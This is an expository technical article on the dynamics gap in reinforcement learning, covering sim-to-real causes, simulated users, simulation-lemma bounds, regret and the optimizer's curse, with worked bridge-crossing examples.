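# The dynamics gap in reinforcement learning: how a mismatch between training and deployment environments breaks policy transfer

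## What the dynamics gap is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent often trains in one environment, called the source environment, and then has to perform in another, called the target environment. A walking robot, for example, may practise for millions of steps in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, before it takes a step on a real floor. The dynamics gap is the difference in how the two environments respond to the same action in the same situation. A motor command that swings the simulated leg forward by five degrees might swing the real leg by four. Anyone who deploys the agent has to judge how much of its performance will carry over to the target environment.

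### Markov decision processes

Formal treatments start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are the transition dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

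J(π) = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ],

where r_t is the reward the agent receives in the state it has reached after t steps. The value function V(s) is the same expected sum counted from state s onward. Its companion Q(s,a) is the expected sum if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The transition dynamics connect the two:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s').

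Because P appears in that equation, a change in the dynamics can change an action's value even if every reward stays the same.

For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork and has to reach a town. One route is a slippery bridge of 10 steps, and the other is a safe road of 20 steps. Every step on the bridge carries a risk of falling, and a fall ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The only reward is 1, for reaching the town. The discount factor γ is 0.98, so each step on the way multiplies the value of arriving by 0.98. The states are the fork, the positions along the two routes, the town and the fall, and the agent makes its only real decision at the fork.

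### Two processes that differ only in their dynamics

Suppose now that the agent trains in a simulator where each bridge step has a 1% risk of a fall, then has to choose a route in a place where the risk is 10%. The map, the available actions, the reward and the discount are the same, and only the transition probabilities P differ. In symbols, the source is (S, A, P_src, r, γ, ρ_0) and the target is (S, A, P_tar, r, γ, ρ_0), where S and A are the sets of states and actions and ρ_0 is the distribution of starting states.

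Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, used this pair of processes to define the problem of finding a policy that earns a high reward in the target from many interactions in the source and a few in the target. Their agent had to be able to act in both environments. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODRL*, extended the problem to cases where one or both environments are available only as recorded data. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two processes for the case where both are available only as recorded data. The dynamics changes in *ODRL*'s test environments include friction or gravity at between a tenth and five times its original strength, joints that can't turn as far, and limbs of a different size.

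Eysenbach and colleagues add a condition about support, the set of transitions with non-zero probability. Every transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source. The bridge meets this condition because an agent can fall in both environments. If the simulated bridge were perfectly safe, the agent would never experience a fall while practicing on it. The source may still allow transitions that the target does not.

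Real projects rarely satisfy the definition exactly. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of transfer from simulators to robots, that a simulated reward may rely on information, such as exact collisions, that cannot be measured on the physical robot. The reward then also differs between source and target. Sensing usually differs too, so the survey uses a partially observable process, which adds a sensor model that specifies the probability of each observation given the true state. A simulated camera that renders shadows wrongly changes the policy's input but not P. "Reality gap" is the wider term for all these differences.

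### Physical causes

A simulator computes the next state from a simplified model of physics, and every simplification can shift P. The table, which follows Aljalbout and colleagues, lists the causes that matter most for robots and a symptom of each.

| Cause | Difference between robot and simulator | Symptom | Heading in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Real surfaces deform, stick, slip and separate; simulators use point contacts and simplified friction laws | The gripper fails to grasp an object, or the object slips | Dynamics |
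| Flexible parts | Real links bend and vibrate, and joints have play; most simulators have perfectly rigid ones | Unexpected behaviour with soft or deformable objects | Dynamics |
| Wrong masses and other parameters | Some properties are hard to measure, and some change over time | The robot overshoots or undershoots | Dynamics |
| Battery voltage | Torque scales with voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age; few simulators include this | Too little torque for the intended motion | Dynamics |
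| Numerical integration | The simulator advances continuous motion in finite time steps | Small errors add up and performance decays over long tasks | Dynamics |
| Actuator lag | Real motors respond late and unevenly; most simulated ones deliver the commanded torque at once | Jerky, delayed or unstable movement at high speed | Actuation |
| Hidden control layers | The manufacturer's firmware filters and limits commands | A command produces a different motion from the expected one | Actuation |
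| Power electronics | Motor drivers add hundreds of microseconds of delay and round commands off | Jitter or dead zones near zero velocity | Actuation |
| Communication delay | Real messages arrive late or get lost | The robot freezes, slows down or drops into a jerky fallback motion | System design |

Some causes of the gap cannot be modelled exactly. Turbulent air is chaotic, so two runs that start almost alike soon diverge, and even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular run. Loose ground disturbs a legged robot at random, and simulators that include these disturbances at all usually model them as simple Gaussian noise, which lacks the correlations found in real ones. Parts also wear and motors heat up, so P_tar drifts, and a simulator that matches the robot now may not match it later.

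NVIDIA's *What Is the Reality Gap?*, a page of course material, sorts the causes of the gap into approximation errors, such as objects passing through each other because simulated time advances in jumps; model errors, such as a wrong mass; and unmodelled dynamics, such as a joint spring missing from the simulator. This grouping is useful in practice because better measurement can correct a wrong mass, but there may be no setting of the existing parameters that reproduces the effect of a missing spring.

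NVIDIA also files actuator response times and network latency under unmodelled dynamics, while Aljalbout and colleagues give them headings of their own. From the policy's side NVIDIA's filing is the natural one. The action a in P(s'|s,a) is the command that the policy issues, and everything that happens between that command and the next state belongs to P. Let u be the torque that a motor actually delivers, B(u|s,a) the probability that command a produces torque u, and F(s'|s,u) the physics of the body under that torque. Then

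P(s'|s,a) = Σ_u B(u|s,a) F(s'|s,u).

A simulator with perfect physics F but a wrong motor model B still has the wrong transition function P. The survey's formula for the reality gap also implies that actuation errors are part of the dynamics gap, since it has terms for dynamics and perception but none for actuation. Eysenbach and colleagues likewise count a disabled joint as a change in dynamics, because the same command no longer moves the leg.

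If a delay makes commands take effect one step late, the next state depends on the previous command, which the original state doesn't include. Adding this pending command to the state makes the problem a Markov decision process again, with dynamics that differ from those of a simulator without delay. A policy that has no record of its last command sees only part of this enlarged state, which makes delay harder to cope with than, say, a heavier leg.

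Separating observation, dynamics and actuation gaps still helps an engineer find the fault, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends reporting them separately.

### Learned models and simulated users

The definition also covers sources other than physics simulators. Eysenbach and colleagues name a practice facility and a learned approximate model of the target. A learned model, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows each action. When an agent trains inside such a model, the network's predictions serve as P_src. Aljalbout and colleagues think that world models learned from real data could have a smaller reality gap than hand-built simulators, but they also list weaknesses, including errors that compound over long predictions and poor generalisation to new environments.

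A dynamics gap can also arise in environments without physics, such as conversation. Developers train chat assistants by reinforcement learning against a second language model that plays the user. The assistant's reply is the action, and the user's reaction determines the next state of the conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the user as the environment's transition function. A language model playing a user is predictable, so its transitions are nearly deterministic, whereas real people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

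Suh and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward but different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained against the role-playing model earned higher rewards with its training partner, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original. Only the simulated user varied in training, so the difference in outcome comes from P_src. However, the move to real people changed more than the dynamics, because the participants also replaced the automatic judges that had supplied the reward.

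Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people. They had 451 paid volunteers and 31 language models play customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information early and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with the models than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The volunteers were playing assigned roles, so the human side of the comparison is also somewhat artificial.

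The two studies' findings seem to conflict. UserLM-8B, a model specialised in imitating users, scored only 62.0 on the index, below several general-purpose models, yet Suh and colleagues followed the UserLM recipe to build the simulator that produced the better assistant. The whole explanation may be that one study used open conversation and the other customer service. But a source environment's resemblance to the target may also be only loosely related to the quality of the policy it produces, a possibility roboticists had come across much earlier.

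### Origins in evolutionary robotics

In the early 1990s a group of researchers began to evolve robot controllers by testing thousands of candidates and recombining the best. This took days on a physical robot, so simulation was appealing. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* in 1995, using a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for seeking light in simulators with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the robot, and with double that level. They then scored how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation, out of ten. Measured noise did best on both tasks, averaging 8 for obstacle avoidance against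 6.2 with no noise and 6.8 with double. The scores were the experimenters' own judgements, based on five evolutionary runs per condition.

The name "off-dynamics" came only in 2020, in a paper by Eysenbach and colleagues. They gave the example of an aggressive driving style that works on a dry racetrack but fails catastrophically on an icy road.

### Dynamics gap, performance gap and regret

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as an average,

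G_dyn = E[ D( P_src(·|s,a) ‖ P_tar(·|s,a) ) ], over pairs (s,a) drawn from the target,

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. One common choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. On a bridge step the source gives 0.99 to staying up and 0.01 to falling, the target gives 0.90 and 0.10, and the distance is 0.09. On a road step it is 0. The formula does not fix which policy produces the pairs, and the choice matters: the average is 0.09 for an agent that sets out across the bridge and 0 for one that keeps to the road.

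The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. It is the absolute difference between that policy's returns in the two environments:

G_perf(π) = | J_src(π) − J_tar(π) |.

Regret in the target compares the policy with the best one available there:

Regret(π) = max over π' of J_tar(π') − J_tar(π).

A policy can have no performance gap and still be a poor choice. If the bridge in the target were perfectly safe, an agent that had learned to take the road would earn the same return there as in the simulator, so its performance gap would be zero even though it walked twice as far as necessary. Aljalbout and colleagues state the objective of transfer as minimising the performance gap, but a policy that fails equally badly in both environments also meets that objective. Someone choosing between policies needs to know the regret, or at least the return in the target.

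The literature uses "sim-to-real gap" for all three. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, use it for regret in the target environment. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, use it for the discrepancy in dynamics in their introduction, but later define it with the same formula as Chen, Hu and Jin. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, use it for the drop in a robot's performance between simulation and reality. A small gap in one paper is therefore not evidence of a small gap in another that defines the term differently.

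The performance gap can be small even when the dynamics gap is large. Aljalbout and colleagues state that successful transfer does not require an exact copy of the real dynamics, provided the policy is robust to the differences. One reason, given earlier in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997), is that a simulator needs to be accurate only about the things that a controller relies on. Jakobi's method was to model those few things simply and randomise everything else, so that no controller could succeed by depending on it. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, he applied this to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. He did not model what happens when legs collide or the belly drags along the ground. The simulated dynamics matched the robot's only while it walked properly, but the evolved controllers still worked on the real machine. The dynamics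 gap was very large when averaged over everything the robot could do, but much smaller over the states that a walking robot visits, which were the ones that mattered for transfer.

Truong and colleagues offer a more recent but less clear case. They trained navigation policies for Spot, a four-legged robot, in two kinds of simulator. One computed the forces on the body and legs 240 times a second; the other teleported the robot to wherever its commanded velocity would have taken it. On the real Spot, over five test routes, the policy from the teleporting simulator always reached its goal, while those from the detailed one succeeded 20–60% of the time. Part of the advantage was speed, since the simpler simulator supplied ten times as much experience in less training time. Its dynamics may also have been more accurate for this task. The policy issued one velocity command per second and Spot's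 built-in controller moved the legs, so assuming that the robot ends up about where it was told to go could well have predicted the next state better than detailed physics with the wrong leg controller. The experiment is good evidence that more physical detail doesn't always make dynamics more accurate, but weaker evidence that inaccurate dynamics do no harm.

A slight mismatch can also make a policy fail. One of the Khepera controllers evolved without noise circled its arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the controller was blind on one side, ran into things. A small difference also matters on the bridge, where a single step differs by only 0.09 between source and target but the agent has to survive ten steps in a row.

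## Calculating how far a mismatch can move a policy's value

Each of the 10 bridge steps multiplies the value of arriving by the discount, 0.98, and by the chance of staying up. In the source that chance is 0.99, so the bridge is worth (0.98 × 0.99)^10 = 0.739. The road has 20 steps and no risk, so it is worth 0.98^20 = 0.668. An agent trained in the source therefore takes the bridge. In the target the chance of staying up is only 0.90, so the bridge is worth (0.98 × 0.90)^10 = 0.285, while the road is still worth 0.668. The performance gap of the bridge policy is 0.739 − 0.285 = 0.454, and its regret is 0.668 − 0.285 = 0.383.

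The two routes are equally good when the risk of a fall is 2% per step. A simulator that sets the risk at 1% recommends the wrong route once it underestimates the true risk by more than one percentage point. Just past that point, the wrong choice reduces the expected return very little, and at a true risk of 3% the regret is still only 0.065. Most of the theory addresses how much return a mismatch loses, which is a separate question from whether it changes the best decision.

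### An exact formula for a fixed policy

Take any policy and hold it fixed. Let P_src now stand for the matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability that the policy moves the agent from s to s' in the source, and let P_tar be the same for the target. Let R be the list of expected rewards in each state, which both environments share. The values then satisfy

V_src = R + γ P_src V_src and V_tar = R + γ P_tar V_tar.

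Subtract the first equation from the second, then add and subtract γ P_tar V_src on the right:

V_tar − V_src = γ P_tar (V_tar − V_src) + γ (P_tar − P_src) V_src.

The unknown difference appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and inverting the matrix in front of it gives

V_tar − V_src = γ (I − γP_tar)^(−1) (P_tar − P_src) V_src,

where I is the identity matrix. Nothing in this formula is approximate. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a set of university lecture slides, proves the same identity for Q.

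The factor (P_tar − P_src) V_src is the error of a single step. For each state, it is the average value of the next state under the target's probabilities minus the average under the source's, using the source's values for both. The matrix (I − γP_tar)^(−1) equals I + γP_tar + γ²P_tar² + …, which counts how often the policy visits each state in the target, with later visits discounted. The performance gap is the sum of the one-step errors, weighted by those visits.

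At every step on the bridge, the probability of falling is 0.09 higher in the target than in the source. A fallen agent has a value of zero, so the first step's error is 0.09 times 0.762, the source value of being one step further on. After discounting, the first step contributes 0.067 to the gap. The last step contributes only 0.028. Its next state is the town, which has a higher value, but most agents in the target fall before reaching the last step. The ten contributions add up to 0.454, which matches the direct calculation.

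A mismatch therefore changes a policy's value only if it occurs in states the policy visits and leads to next states that differ in value between the source and the target. An agent on the road is unaffected by the error on the bridge. An agent on the bridge would also be unaffected if the simulator put it on the left-hand planks and the real bridge put it on the right-hand ones, as long as both led equally safely to the town. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that a learned world model can be at a total variation distance of 1 from the real dynamics, the largest possible, and still give the value of every policy exactly. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions.

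The same fact reduces the number of samples needed to learn a model. Jamieson compares two analyses of an agent that estimates P by sampling every state and action. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of states if the whole distribution of next states has to be accurate, but only in proportion to the number of states if just the average value of the next state under the optimal policy does.

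Swapping source and target gives a second exact formula, V_tar − V_src = γ (I − γP_src)^(−1) (P_tar − P_src) V_tar. It uses visits in the source and values in the target, whereas the first formula uses visits in the target and values in the source. Both also require the difference between the dynamics. Before deployment, an engineer usually has only the source quantities in each formula. Both formulas also assume that each value function is correct for its own environment, and a critic trained on mixed data does not satisfy that assumption.

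### The simulation lemma

When the exact difference between the dynamics is unknown but its size has a known limit, the identity gives a bound on the difference in value. The best-known bound of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They used it to work out how many times an agent must visit a state before the model it learns from its own experience is good enough to plan with. The lemma requires every transition probability and every average reward in the model to be correct to within some α. The returns of any policy in the model and in the environment then differ by at most ε, provided α is of the order of (ε/(N T G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps that matter under the discount, and G the largest possible return over T steps.

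The proof works with whole paths through the environment. Paths that include a very rare transition contribute little to the return because they are improbable. On all other paths, every transition is reasonably likely, so a small absolute error in its probability is also a small percentage error. The ratio between each transition's probabilities in the two environments is therefore close to one, and the product of these ratios over T steps is still close to one.

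Later authors replaced this with a shorter proof and a different measure of error, the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and is therefore twice the total variation distance. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), and that the L1 distance between the next-state distributions is at most ε_T in every state. For two environments with the same rewards, the modern simulation lemma is

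|V_tar(s) − V_src(s)| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1−γ)²) for every state s.

The proof starts from the equation for V_tar − V_src above, before the inversion. Its last term is the effect of one wrong step. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and subtracting the midpoint of that range from all of them changes nothing, because both distributions sum to one. The remaining numbers are at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in size, so one wrong step changes the value by at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The other term is γ times an average of the differences at the next states, which cannot exceed γ times the largest difference anywhere. Call that largest difference Δ. Then

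Δ ≤ γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from how much value a single wrong step can lose, and the other comes from the number of steps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon and note that the possible loss grows with its square. They give this as the reason some methods run an agent for fewer than ten steps at a time inside a learned model.

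With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. An L1 error of 0.02, which means that one transition in a hundred goes to the wrong state, gives a bound of 99 on the difference in value. An error of 0.2 gives a bound of 990, which is uninformative because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

### Why the lemma overcounts, and the tight bound

At every step, the recursion adds ε_T/2 to the probability that the agent has gone astray, as if it could not have gone astray earlier. This overcounts, because an agent that has already fallen off the bridge cannot fall off it again. If ε_T/2 is 1%, the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200.

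*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) avoids this by tracking how much the state distributions in the two environments still overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the two environments' next-state distributions from any state, so d = ε_T/2. Both environments start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. At least a fraction 1−d of it survives each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−d)^t. For d = 0.01, this lower bound is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. It approaches zero but never becomes negative.

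The overlapping part of the probability earns the same reward in both environments. At worst, the rest earns 1 at every step in one environment and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step t can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−d)^t, and adding these differences up with their discounts gives

|V_tar(s) − V_src(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−d)).

Lobel and Parr's full theorem also allows the rewards to differ. The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99.

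| Largest L1 error | Total variation distance d | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

For small errors the two bounds nearly agree, and Lobel and Parr show that the old one is the best linear approximation to the new one near zero error. As a share of the largest possible value, the new bound is γd/(1−γ+γd). It reaches one half when γd = 1−γ, which means a step is about as likely to go wrong as the discount is to "end" the episode. With γ = 0.99, a simulator that misplaces about 1% of its transitions could in principle misestimate a policy's value by about half the largest possible value.

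This is the tightest bound possible from d and γ alone, because a pair of two-state environments attains it. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. In the source, the agent stays forever in whichever state it starts in, so the rewarding state has a value of 100. In the target, the agent slips from the rewarding state to the other with probability 0.01 per step and never returns, which lowers the value to 50.3. The difference of 49.7 equals the bound. The bridge has the same structure, since a fall there is also permanent. In a target where the agent could climb back up and continue, the same error per step would lower the value much less.

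For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discount, Lobel and Parr derive a corresponding pair of bounds. Over 100 steps with an L1 error of 0.02, the older method bounds the change in value at 49.5 out of a possible 100, and the overlap method bounds it at 36.6.

### From one policy's gap to the regret of the chosen policy

Both bounds compare one policy with itself in two environments. The person deploying it also wants to know how much better some other policy would have done. Let π_src be the best policy in the source and π* the best one in the target. The regret of π_src splits into

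[J_tar(π*) − J_src(π*)] + [J_src(π*) − J_src(π_src)] + [J_src(π_src) − J_tar(π_src)].

The J_src terms cancel in pairs, so the sum is the regret, J_tar(π*) − J_tar(π_src). The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π_src is the best policy in the source. Each outer bracket is the difference between one policy's returns in the two environments. If no such difference exceeds ε, the regret is at most 2ε. If training stops short of the best source policy, that shortfall in source return is added to the bound.

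In the bridge example, π* is the policy that takes the road. Its value is the same in both environments, so the first bracket is 0. The middle bracket is 0.668 − 0.739 = −0.071 and the last is 0.454, so the three sum to 0.383.

In the worst case, regret comes close to twice the tight bound. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses once between two rooms, after which the dynamics alone determine its state. In the target, room A gives a reward of 1 per step forever and room B gives 0.02, so their values are 100 and 2. In the source, the agent has a 0.01 probability per step of moving from room A to a state with no reward, and the same probability of moving from room B to a state that gives 1 per step forever. The source values are 50.3 for A and 50.8 for B. The agent picks B and has a regret of 98, while twice the tight bound is 99.5. Regret this large requires the source to undervalue the good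 option and overvalue the bad one. An undirected error would rarely do both, but policy search favours policies that the source overvalues, which makes the overvaluation much more likely.

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, criticise earlier work on transfer for relying only on the same-policy bound, which even a policy that performs poorly in both environments can satisfy. Their own bound on the loss in the target environment has one term for the dynamics mismatch and another for how far the policy falls short of the best one the source data support. Both terms must be small for the bound to guarantee a small loss.

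The first bracket poses a different difficulty because it concerns a policy that nobody has deployed. If the risk is 10% in the simulator but 1% on the real bridge, the agent takes the road, and its regret is 0.739 − 0.668 = 0.071. It cannot discover this regret by taking the road, however often it does so. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) analyses this problem for a retailer that computes its stores' orders from a simulator fitted to old sales. When a store sells out of its usual order, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would also have sold out. If demand keeps drifting in a way that affects only the outcome of the untried order, accumulated regret grows with the square of the running time, even if the retailer keeps refitting the simulator to new sales.

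An engineer can also use the argument to test a particular decision. Zhu and colleagues show that a candidate policy is certain to beat a reference policy in the target if its advantage in the source exceeds the sum of the two policies' possible errors. The bridge's advantage in the source is 0.071 and the road's error is zero, so the bridge passes only if the error in its own value is certain to be less than 0.071. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) similarly shows that if the best option's true value exceeds the second best's by more than 2ε, a selector whose estimates are all within ε of the true values picks the best option.

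### What worst-case bounds leave out

At γ = 0.99, the tight bound and the factor of two guarantee a regret below 5% of the largest possible value only if the total variation distance stays below 0.00026 in every state, or about one misplaced transition in 3,900. No simulator with the contact and friction errors described earlier could meet this requirement, yet many policies transfer. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy will fail.

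For the bridge task, with γ = 0.98 and d = 0.09, the simulation lemma gives 220 and the tight bound gives 40.8, though nobody can earn more than 1. Both are too large because they allow for a reward at every step, while the bridge has a single reward at the end. The overlap after ten steps is at least 0.91^10 = 0.389, so with only a final reward the gap is at most 0.98^10 × (1 − 0.389) = 0.499, not far above the true 0.454. For tasks scored once at the end, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* uses a simpler bound of H steps times the error per step, capped at 1. With the discount, this gives 0.735 for the bridge.

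A bound based on the largest error anywhere also gives every policy the same margin. The road gets as wide a margin as the bridge, even though the road's value is exactly right, so the bound cannot help anyone choose between them. Luo and colleagues also point out that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess, because a model's training loss is an average over the states in its data.

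Even an exact figure for the value error would not show whether the policy is good. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, tested four learned agents on a small grid where moves sometimes slip sideways, across many slip probabilities and step penalties that the agents had not trained on. The agent trained on varied slip probabilities but a single step penalty had the largest average value error, 0.263, yet it chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, second only to the full method. An agent trained on a single slip probability had a smaller error, 0.186, but chose the optimal action in only 86.8% of states. An error that shifts the value of every action by the same amount doesn't change which action the agent chooses. The percentages count states rather than lost reward, so a wrong move next to the penalty square counts as much as a harmless detour. In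 the regret bound the paper proves for its own method, one mismatch term has the factor 1/(1−γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99.

### Averaging over the states that the policy visits

The exact identity weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and Zhu and colleagues get a better bound by keeping those weights. For each visited state and action, they multiply the total variation distance by the span of the value function (its largest value minus its smallest), then add up the weighted results. The bound for the road is now zero. With discounting, the bound for the bridge is 0.534, because values range from 0 for a fall to 1 for the town.

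That calculation uses visits in the target, so it requires knowing how soon agents fall there. The second version of the identity instead uses visits in the source, which are easy to measure in a simulator. The bound for the bridge then rises to 0.773, because agents in the source stay up longer and pass through more of the faulty steps.

A third option is to average the error over recorded data. Luo and colleagues present such a bound as "Simulation Lemma II", which measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a transition and the model's. Training a probabilistic model minimises nearly the same quantity, so an engineer can estimate it. The bound has a second term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, since a small average error over the old policy's states guarantees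 little about the error in other states.

The resulting guarantee is much weaker. Its first term is the square root of the model's error, measured as an average divergence, multiplied by √2 γ/(1−γ)² for rewards of at most 1. At γ = 0.99, this term reaches 100, the largest value a policy can have, once the average divergence is about 0.00005. The divergence is infinite if the model rules out something that can happen, such as when a robot can fall from a real bridge but not from the simulated one. The lemma explains why model error and policy change both matter, but the bound is too loose to be of much use for long tasks.

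### Measuring how far apart the next states are

Another weakness of total variation distance, which affects robots in particular, is that it treats two next states as completely different whether they are a millimetre or a metre apart. In the earlier example, a command swings the simulated leg by five degrees and the real one by four. If both legs respond without randomness, the two next-state distributions have no overlap, so the total variation distance is 1 and the tight bound at γ = 0.99 is 99 out of 100.

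The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the difference into account. It is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, and for the leg it is one degree. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares an environment that randomly adds a number c₁ to the state or subtracts it with a model that does the same with c₂. If the two numbers differ, however slightly, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

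A distance between states limits the loss of value only if nearby states have similar values. The usual way to require this is a Lipschitz condition: the values of two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. A one-step error then costs at most L times the Wasserstein distance W, and the identity turns this into

|J_tar(π) − J_src(π)| ≤ γL/(1−γ) × (average W over the visited states).

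If one degree of leg angle changes the value by at most 0.01, the bound for the leg at γ = 0.99 falls from 99 to 0.99.

*SPiDR* (2025), a method for keeping robots within safety limits when they move from simulation to reality, applies this bound to expected safety costs and takes the average over states visited in simulation. L must then hold for the costs in the real environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead averages over recorded data and multiplies by a coverage constant to account for policies that visit states rarely found in the data.

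The size of L depends largely on whether the dynamics shrink or amplify small differences between states. If one step multiplies the distance between two states, or two distributions over states, by at most K, then small values of K limit how far errors grow. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a model is wrong by at most Δ in Wasserstein distance at each step, its error after n steps, with the same actions taken in the model and the environment, is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)). Only one of the two has to satisfy the condition on K, so the bound can use the smaller of their K values. With an error of one millimetre per step, the total after 50 steps stays below 10 millimetres if K = 0.9, but can reach 50 millimetres if K = 1 and 1.16 metres if K = 1.1. A policy that steers back to its intended path can bring K below 1 for the robot and controller together, which is one reason feedback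 makes transfer easier.

If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, the value error is at most γK_RΔ/((1−γ)(1−γK)), which is the previous formula with L = K_R/(1−γK). Asadi and colleagues show that this bound is exact for some linear systems. It applies only if γK is below 1, the same condition that *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses to guarantee that optimal values are Lipschitz.

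When the dynamics increase the distance between states faster than discounting reduces its effect, there may be no finite L. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) gives an example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, every step doubles it up to a maximum of 1, and the reward equals the state. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and earns nothing. With γ = 0.98, an agent that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 after ten steps and earns 41.7 out of a possible 50. An error of 0.001 in a simulator's starting state could therefore change the predicted return by most of its maximum value.

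Falls and collisions cause similar problems in robotics. At the edge of the bridge, moving an agent one centimetre sideways can change it from probably reaching the town to already falling. The value drops from about 0.7 to 0 over that centimetre, so L is at least 70 per metre. A bound that holds everywhere must use that figure even for the flat ground in the middle of the road.

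## How training in the source environment exploits the mismatch

The bounds based on the largest error cover the case where a policy encounters that error at every step. A policy chosen without regard to the simulator would rarely do so, but training pushes a policy towards this worst case. An optimiser keeps whatever behaviour scores highly in the source. The score can be high because the behaviour is good or because the source overestimates its return, and the score alone does not show which.

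### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an engineer has 100 policies that would all earn the same return in the target. Each policy's score in the simulator is that return plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked without looking at the scores has an expected error of zero. The policy with the highest score has an expected error of about 2.5, the average of the largest of 100 such errors, so its score is far too high even though each score is unbiased before selection. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 3.2 for 1,000 policies and 3.9 for 10,000.

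Operations researchers call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) derives a formula that estimates and subtracts the bias, but it requires data from the true distribution, which for a transferred policy means data from the target environment. Running more episodes in the simulator averages out random variation across episodes but does not correct the simulator's errors.

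In the example, the winner is overrated but no worse than the other 99. If the true returns also vary, with the same spread as the errors, the winner scores about 3.5 above the average, and its true return is about 1.8 above the average. Half of the apparent gain disappears on transfer, but the training was still worthwhile. With errors three times as large, the winner scores 7.9 above the average, but its true return is only 0.8 above.

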